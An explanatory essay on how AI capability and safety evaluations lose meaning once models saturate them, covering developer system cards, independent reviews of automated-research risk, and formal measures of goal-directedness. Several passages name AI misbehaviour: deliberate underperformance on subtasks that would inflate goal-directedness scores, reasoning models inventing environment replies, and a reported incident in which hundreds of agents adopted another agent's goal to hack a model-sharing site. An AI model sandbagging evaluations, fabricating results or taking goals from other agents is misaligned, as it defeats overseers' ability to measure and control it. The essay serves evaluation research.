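ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs and combining the results much as Elo does. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October results included proofs for 90 of these 500. But an important problem can turn out to have a short solution, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a problem is hard. The ranking also depends on the AI models used, which may judge importance in similar ways.

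A Rasch scale would give better evidence of difficulty, but several systems would have to try the same unsolved problems independently, with the same computing budget. Developers would have to keep their solutions private until the others had tried, and they have little reason to do that when the first to publish gets the credit.

Counting only full solutions also ignores partial progress. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's October result excluded zeros from a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out, but a count of full solutions would have stayed at zero until 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis with internal Claude models.

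Even a perfect system might not reach 100% on a list of open problems. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Other open problems may have the same property, but nobody knows how many do. A proof that a problem can't be settled would count as a resolution on some lists but not on others.

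## What can a safety test show once every strong model passes it?

A solved problem proves that a system can do at least that much, but safety decisions need an upper limit on what it can do. Before AI developers release a model, they check whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. They often can't test the dangerous ability itself, so they choose an easier task that any dangerous system could do. For example, a model that can't make a short program run faster can't replace the staff of an AI laboratory.

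To rule out a danger, testers can give a model a task that is easier than the dangerous one. A failure is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, as long as it tried and had suitable tools. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the setup can matter. A pass leaves the question open, because a harmless model may also pass.

### How a pass loses its meaning

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is above the threshold, and models above it pass the test 99% of the time. At first, only 5% of harmless models pass. A few years later, 97% do. The chance that a model is dangerous, given that it passed, is

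at first: 0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

later: 0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 10.2%

The later pass barely changes the testers' initial 10% estimate. A failure is also weaker evidence than it was before. At first, a failure would have lowered the estimate to about 0.1%, but later it lowers it only to 3.6%, because even a harmless model now fails only through a rare mistake.

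The test is even worse at showing how far above the threshold a model is. If a model just above the threshold passes 99% of the time and one far above it passes 99.9%, a pass raises the odds of the higher level by less than 1%. Passing twenty independent tests of this kind would raise those odds by only about a fifth.

### From research tasks to a survey of 16 people

Anthropic ran into this problem with its autonomy tests, which measure whether a model could do AI research by itself. It reports them in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In November 2025, Anthropic still tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a long list of tasks, including training a language model and writing a new kind of compiler, and also surveyed its own staff.

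Three months later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the card, as quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". ASL-4 was Anthropic's next safety level, with stricter safeguards. According to the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

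METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, there was very little risk that the model could automate research anywhere.

The survey question is closer to the real danger than a speed-up is, because a researcher's job includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a result looks wrong. But the survey covered only 16 people. Even if they had been chosen at random and all agreed, up to about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed. They were also judging their own employer's product.

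Mowshowitz thought in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and might not get the right answer for Opus 5. When Opus 5 came out in July, he complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

Between those two releases, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours, according to the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*. By then, Anthropic had changed its policy to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, notes that Anthropic still considered catastrophic risk low, but that this conclusion involved judgement calls because the model had saturated many tests.

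### Comparing each model with the last

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risks. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic admits in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It therefore treats its strong models as if they do and applies the matching safeguards, which makes the exact answer less important. This is a sensible way to deal with a saturated test, though the developer may apply safeguards it doesn't need.

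Anthropic has not done the same for CB-2, so it still has to decide whether each model is below it. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area and that Opus 5 was also below CB-2.

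In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The weaknesses are the stronger evidence that Opus 5.5 is also below it, because a failure can rule out a capability. Similarity is weaker evidence because small improvements add up. If each of five models is only slightly better than the one before, the fifth may be well above the first, and an early mistake about the threshold carries over to all of them.

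In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. That doubt seems justified where the judgment rests on comparisons with earlier models, because these comparisons work best when abilities grow gradually. If a new model overcame several weaknesses at once, earlier models' results would have given little warning.

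Saturation can also make an alarming result hard to interpret. In one Anthropic test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training ran a simulated influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company cautioned that the test appeared saturated. A saturated test can't distinguish between strong models, so a high score on it is weak evidence of danger.

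### How evaluators replaced the hacking tests

Models reached top scores on hacking benchmarks just as quickly. Older benchmarks set narrow puzzles, such as a scripted challenge or a search for known bugs. Mythos Preview scored 100% on one of them, Cybench, according to hugobowne's summary of the model's card. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that Slater's team considered these tests "useless" by late 2025.

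Benchmarks can miss real differences between models that score near the maximum. In early comparisons, Mythos Preview looked about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives two reasons. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others had tested the April version, which was much better at developing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw), but scores on many of their benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show it. Newer benchmarks showed a large gap.

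For Opus 5, Anthropic added two new benchmarks to three others, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The larger set could distinguish between finding flaws in software, at which Opus 5 had improved, and exploiting them, at which it was far behind Mythos 5.

Harder cybersecurity tests could distinguish between strong models again, because a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked, and testers can always build a better-defended network. Biology has no equally safe and direct test of the most dangerous abilities.

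Constantin reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

### Trend lines

Evaluators without a hard enough test can check whether a new model is about as capable as earlier progress would suggest. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by extending the trend in time horizons six months ahead, using an aggressive estimate of growth. It concluded that further development would pose low risk if the trend held, but said it couldn't rule out a sudden break, for example from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power.

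By June 2026, METR had to rely more on the trend. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The results fitted the trend, as did a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

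Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 then cited METR's testing as consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model was on trend. But the two assessments were not fully independent, because METR had used information from Anthropic to reach its conclusion.

METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness, because OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores that METR used in place of a time horizon. METR (2026) concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

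### METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, METR (2026) examined the claims that using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and that AI had already dramatically accelerated this work while Anthropic was developing the model.

METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. The tasks included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning using a set of rated arguments.

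METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether Opus 5.5 had crossed any particular threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic concluded that the model remained "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It described the external test findings as consistent with this.

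The second claim is about a company, so tests of a model can't settle it. For a report published in November, Anthropic gave METR much more information, including internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report's main result, which is that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

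The acceleration was much easier to see in data that included unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. A trend line can therefore look steady to outsiders even after progress inside the company has sped up.

METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement in September. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have sped it up 1.6-fold, which is less than a doubling. But Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed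 the early warning threshold.

### Judgement that others can check

People who work with a model can notice weaknesses that its test scores don't show. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. But when METR's staff gave it a more open-ended research task, they saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information.

Outsiders can't easily check such judgements, though, and the evidence often comes from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Giving evaluators more access doesn't fully solve the problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,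 saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers can't repeat the analysis. METR also notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Self-reports are also a problem because people may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median answers were that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

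An experiment can replace some of these opinions with measurements. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same language-model training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

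Another team could repeat this experiment without a developer's private data. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. It also comes from a single task with an obvious measure of success, whereas a laboratory has to decide which experiments are worth running and wait for them to finish.

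## How is goal-directedness measured, and against what ideal?

A model that fails a safety test may lack the ability or may not have tried. Its capability score is the same in both cases, so some researchers separately measure how far a system's behaviour serves a goal. These measures also need a reference point, usually an ideal agent. The choice of ideal determines what the score means and what happens when the system is better than the people measuring it.

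### Full use of a system's own abilities

Earlier researchers often treated goal-directedness as success at a task, which makes a clumsy but determined system look aimless. The scale of Everitt and colleagues, on which 1 means full use of a system's own abilities, avoids this:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

The return is the total reward on a task, such as the height of a tower in centimetres, averaged over many attempts. The random return is the return of a policy that picks actions at random. The full-use return is the highest return that any policy with the same relevant abilities could achieve.

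Suppose random building produces towers of 15 cm on average, and a system that used all its abilities would reach 18 cm. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its score is

(17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67

A more capable system that could reach 19 cm but also builds to 17 cm scores only 0.5, because it leaves more of its ability unused.

If the first system's towers average 18.6 cm, its score is 3.6 / 3 = 1.2, so the testers must have misjudged its abilities. Human performance isn't part of the formula. A system far better than any person scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, and so does a much weaker one.

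### The block-stacking tasks

To apply the formula, the researchers gave language models three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In some tasks the models had to measure the blocks with an unreliable instrument, whose readings had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They could measure as often as they liked. With one reading of each, a model would correctly judge an 8.5 cm block taller than an 8 cm one only about two times in three. Averaging 20 readings of each would raise this to 97%.

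| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The above, plus building a given arrangement |
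| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at first | All five |

In the building stage of Plan and Execute, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the environment's reply had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

The full-use return comes from a simulation. For Information Gathering, the researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A program then took the blocks from the real task, added a recorded error to each true height, and chose the two that seemed tallest. For example, blocks of 9.0, 8.4 and 8.1 cm with errors of −0.2, −0.3 and +0.4 cm appear to be 8.8, 8.1 and 8.5 cm. The program picks the first and third, whose true total is 17.1 cm instead of the possible 17.4 cm. The average over 10,000 such runs is the return the model would be expected to get if it measured as carefully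 in the real task as it did when measuring was its only task.

The other simulations work the same way. For Cognitive Effort, the program draws as many arrangements as the model listed, adds the model's typical errors in judging them, and then its errors in selecting one.

### How eight language models scored

Everitt and colleagues tested 2024 and early 2025 versions of three Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o), Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tried reasoning models but excluded them because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

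Most of the models scored below 1, which represents full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two measuring tasks their shortfall was small enough that it could have been chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when the estimate was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking more.

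Goal-directedness scores did not simply follow capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, and this lowered their goal-directedness scores. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built as well within the larger task as they did when building was the whole task.

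Language models can also get worse as a conversation grows longer, which would look like a lack of effort. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. The models usually did better this way than on the whole task, so length doesn't fully explain the drop. Length may explain more of the drop for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in some of the long conversations.

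The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement fell well short of closing the gap to full use of its capabilities.

### Where the estimate of ability goes wrong

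The method assumes that models try harder on small subtasks than on the larger task. If a model makes just as little effort on the subtasks, the reference point is too low. Suppose the system in the earlier example could reach 18 cm but also takes too few readings in the subtask, so the simulation predicts only 17 cm. Its actual result of 17 cm then scores 1 instead of 0.67. Deliberately doing badly on the subtasks would raise the score in the same way. A score above 1 shows that there is an error, but a score of exactly 1 may also be wrong.

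A model can also do better on the large task than its subtask results predict, even if it used its full capability on the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may notice a mistake from one step while working on the next.

Easy tasks hide a lack of effort in a different way. With three blocks, the best answer in the Cognitive Effort task is always to put the tallest block on its own. Any two blocks together are at least 10 cm high and no single block is higher than that, so the single block is always the lower tower. A system that just picks the largest number will score 1, even if it would give up at once on a harder problem.

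The forum post *GDM paper* argues that the measure is already mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. If so, these tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Harder tasks might separate the models again, but testers must also be able to split each task into parts and calculate the result of the whole from them. This is easy for towers of blocks, but nobody knows how to calculate the quality of a research project from a scientist's separate scores in reading, statistics and writing.

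The formula is also unstable for weak systems. If a system's full-use return is 15.3 cm and random building gives 15 cm, an error of 0.1 cm in its actual return changes its score by a third.

Finally, the score covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it might stop measuring because it is weighing accuracy against length. Everitt and colleagues compare this to how people and animals trade an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

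### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it will do. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much assuming a goal improves predictions of the system's behavior.

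In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid and can see whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, which are equally likely. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes no goal gives each direction a probability of 50%. One who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, but makes mistakes, can give 80% to the direction of the cheese. The measure scores both observers by the average natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse did:

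with the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

without it: ln 0.5 = −0.69

goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the first observer can predict its direction with certainty. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score rises to 0.69.

The observer needs a model of how a system with a given goal behaves when it isn't perfect. For every level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) In a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

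e^(*β* × expected utility of the action)

Utility measures how well an outcome serves the goal. When *β* is 0, the policy chooses at random, and as *β* grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The measure uses whichever *β* best predicts the system's behavior, so a system doesn't have to be competent to get a positive score. Doubling all the utilities doesn't affect the score, because halving *β* then gives the same predictions.

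The best *β* can also be negative. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a system's score could be given a minus sign, but they keep the simpler version.

### Why the score has a maximum

Suppose a system chooses among *n* actions. An observer who assumes no goal gives each of them a probability of 1/*n*, which has the logarithm −ln *n*. The observer who assumes a goal can't give any action a probability above 1, so the logarithm of that probability is never above 0. The difference is therefore at most

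0 − (−ln *n*) = ln *n*

For a series of decisions, the maximum is the sum of these values. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, for one decision between two directions, and 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9, for ten decisions among four directions. The minimum is 0, because the observer may always use random behaviour as a prediction.

A system reaches maximum goal-directedness if it follows the only optimal policy. This policy never chooses at random, since mixing in any other action would lower the expected utility. No other policy achieves the same expected utility, so the observer's model of the highest level of success is that same policy, and it predicts every action with probability 1.

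Optimal behaviour scores less when several actions are equally good. If two of four directions are best, the observer can give each only 50%, and even a perfect system scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 for that decision instead of 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues saw this effect in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time:

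| Squares in the goal | Score for the stated goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The policy was optimal in every row, but its score for the stated goal roughly halved because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of deliberate aim than reaching a small one. The scores in the last column come from using a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour. These scores stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest squares of the target, as if only those counted. The search can miss the best explanation, which is probably why it gave only 34.3 in the first row, where the stated goal gives 37.8.

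Scores from different tasks are comparable only if the tasks offer the same number of choices and are about equally demanding. Within one task, two systems that follow the only optimal policy get the same score, as they should, because they behave identically.

The measure is also sensitive to the kind of mistakes a system makes. In CliffWorld, a policy that took a random action 10% of the time and the best action otherwise scored only 2.4 for the stated goal. The likely reason is that the formula for imperfect agents makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas this policy's random actions are as common near the cliff as anywhere else. A system that consistently pursues a goal but sometimes acts at random can look much less goal-directed than it is.

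### Actions and goals outside the observer's model

An observer has to decide in advance which actions and outcomes to include. Suppose the mouse ignores the cheese and always runs left because its nest is there. It reaches the cheese half the time, so its score for cheese is 0. If the observer considers where the mouse ends up rather than whether it gets the cheese, the score is 0.69.

An action missing from the observer's model can have the same effect. Suppose a lever on the right brings the mouse its cheese wherever the cheese is, and the observer doesn't know about the lever. The mouse runs right every time and always gets the cheese, but in the observer's model it approaches the cheese only half the time and seems to have no interest in it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness and doesn't necessarily mean that the system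 lacks it. The warning matters most for a very capable system, which is more likely to find an action that its observer has missed.

The observer may also know every action but be unable to work out which is best. Suppose a chess program always plays the better of two moves. The observer relies on an engine that prefers the better move in only 70% of positions and always rates the difference between the moves as equally large. The program then agrees with the engine 70% of the time and scores 0.08 per move, while a weaker program that always copies the engine's choice scores 0.69. Manheim's grandmasters would have made the same kind of misreading. This can't happen in CliffWorld, because a computer can work out the optimal policy exactly.

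If the observer may assume any goal about a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the observer can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

One of their theorems makes the choice of outcomes somewhat easier. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. An observer who suspects a system of planning for next week can therefore look for evidence in how it affects tomorrow's outcomes, again provided that the observer knows all the routes by which the system could affect next week's.

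### Agents and devices

Even if a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than random guessing, a simple mechanical rule may predict it better still. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore compares explaining a system as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with explaining it as an agent, which pursues a goal. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. AlphaGo's neural network is easier to explain as an agent, because a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

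If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) / (P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device))

In the experiment, a triangle moved around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and made occasional mistakes. A device chose each move from its previous move and what was directly in front of it, so it could follow rules such as "turn right at a wall". The results for five paths were:

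| Path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

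The inefficient path gives much stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because it is longer and harder to explain as a simple reaction. The odds therefore measure how sure the observer can be that the system has a goal, not how well it pursues that goal. A more efficient agent takes fewer steps, so it may look less like an agent.

The result for the fourth path depends on the researchers letting agents change their goal along the way. Otherwise, the same path would have been about a trillion times more likely as the work of a device than as the work of an agent. Orseau and colleagues allow only these two explanations, so the random path, which fits neither, is assigned to the one that fits less badly.

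Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a system's internal states. The comparison of agents and devices is also hard to apply to a system as strong as AlphaGo, because predicting even one move from the short description "It wants to win at Go" requires a program that plays Go about as well.

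### Do the errors of a language model follow from its beliefs?

In their grid study, Arghal and colleagues also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning language model from OpenAI, to find out why it strayed from the shortest route. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

| Grid | Share of optimal moves |
|---|---|
| 7 squares a side | 97.3% |
| 15 squares a side | 78.7% |
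| No inner walls | 100% |
| Maze | 66.6% |

The model made a smaller share of optimal moves when walls were added, probably because mazes are harder rather than because it became less goal-directed. If so, using that share to measure goal-directedness would be misleading. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance, which supports the view that it was responding to the task itself.

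The researchers then added distractions. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one of them passed a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. Because both routes are optimal, a score based on optimal moves can't detect this preference. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys usually lead to progress.

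The researchers read the model's beliefs using probes, which are small networks trained to recover a fact from a larger model's internal activity. One probe predicted the content of every square in the grid, with about 75% accuracy before the model started its written reasoning and 60% afterwards. A simpler linear probe reached only about 39%. The better probe tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the model's position or the goal, but even in the largest grids its best guess was on average less than two squares off.

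Arghal and colleagues used these decoded maps to check whether each wrong move would have been right if the map had been accurate. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. They conclude that many of the errors came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figure overstates the evidence for it. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so about half of all wrong moves would count as optimal even on a map with the goal in a random place. The decoded maps also fit the model's moves less well than the real grid did. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real one. If the maps captured what the model was acting on, one would expect them to fit better than the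 real grid. They did fit better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but with more positions to choose from, almost any move will be optimal for one of them.

Another probe tested whether the model's plan could be read from its activity. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time using activity from after the reasoning and 41.5% using activity from before it, compared with 25% for a random guess. The earlier activity was more informative about the next five moves together. From it, the probe got all five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

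A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points the probes had read from, had no effect, so it is unclear whether the model's moves depend on what the probes found.

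### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging than they seem. If there is no cheese in the grid, or if the cheese is a black hole that pulls the mouse in no matter which way it runs, aimless wandering is as good as any other policy. They take this to mean that a measure can't tell pursuit from wandering. But maximum entropy goal-directedness is 0 for everything the mouse does in these cases, because nothing it does affects the outcome. That seems right, since its behaviour there gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

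Their argument about how to describe a goal is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. It may want to eat now or to keep the cheese from another mouse. All of these goals predict the same run, and an observer can invent endless others. Describing the goal is even harder when other agents are involved. If one of two hungry mice walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the second mouse has to guess which. To model this, an observer has to work out what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

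They also doubt that probes can find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and used a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and the classifier was given raw weights rather than activity. Arghal and colleagues' probes did much better than chance, but they detected positions and planned moves, which are not the same as a goal.

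The best reply is that goal-directedness depends on an observer's choices, but this does not make it arbitrary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to stated candidate goals. Anyone who accepts the description of the mouse, its two directions and its possible desire for cheese will calculate the same value, 0.19. Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger on a moving train can correctly say that a suitcase on board is at rest, while someone on the platform can correctly say that it is moving fast.

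We still have to choose which description to use, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* shows how wide the choice is. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal. A system indifferent to everything could behave in any way, so no behaviour rules out indifference. The paper leaves open how to choose among such descriptions, but suggests that one could prefer those that predict or explain more.

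Prediction can settle many disputes. Suppose the cheese has always been on the left, so "it wants cheese" and "it wants to go left" fit the mouse's behavior equally well. The observers then move the cheese to the right, and the mouse runs right in nine of ten trials. If the mouse is expected to follow its goal 90% of the time under either description, this result is 9⁸, or about 43 million, times more likely under the first. Dennett took a similar position. He imagined Martians intelligent enough to predict human society particle by particle, without thinking of beliefs or desires. They would not need to see people as agents, but he held that the patterns people describe in terms of beliefs and desires would still be there.

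Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about goals that no test has yet separated. An observer can move the cheese but can't try every situation, and two goals that imply the same behaviour in every test so far may lead to very different behaviour in the next one. The right test is also harder to think of when the system is more capable than the observer, because the observer has to work out what each goal would lead the system to do.

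There is a practical reason to keep trying to measure goal-directedness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that precise definitions of goal and belief for AI systems are still missing, but it rejects the old view that software has no goals of its own and only carries out its operator's goals. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal they had received from another AI agent, not from a person, which was to hack Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

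Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place many agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without first defining a goal. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to measure. But someone would still have to decide which patterns count as persistent or harmful, and observers could disagree about that as easily as about what the mouse wants.

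## Can goal-directedness be measured beyond the reference?

The ratio that Everitt and colleagues use has an upper limit of 1, and the upper limit of MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy measure is set by the number of available actions. On a task that requires no sacrifice, a system that would abandon the goal at the first inconvenience can get the same top score as one that would give up almost anything to pursue it.

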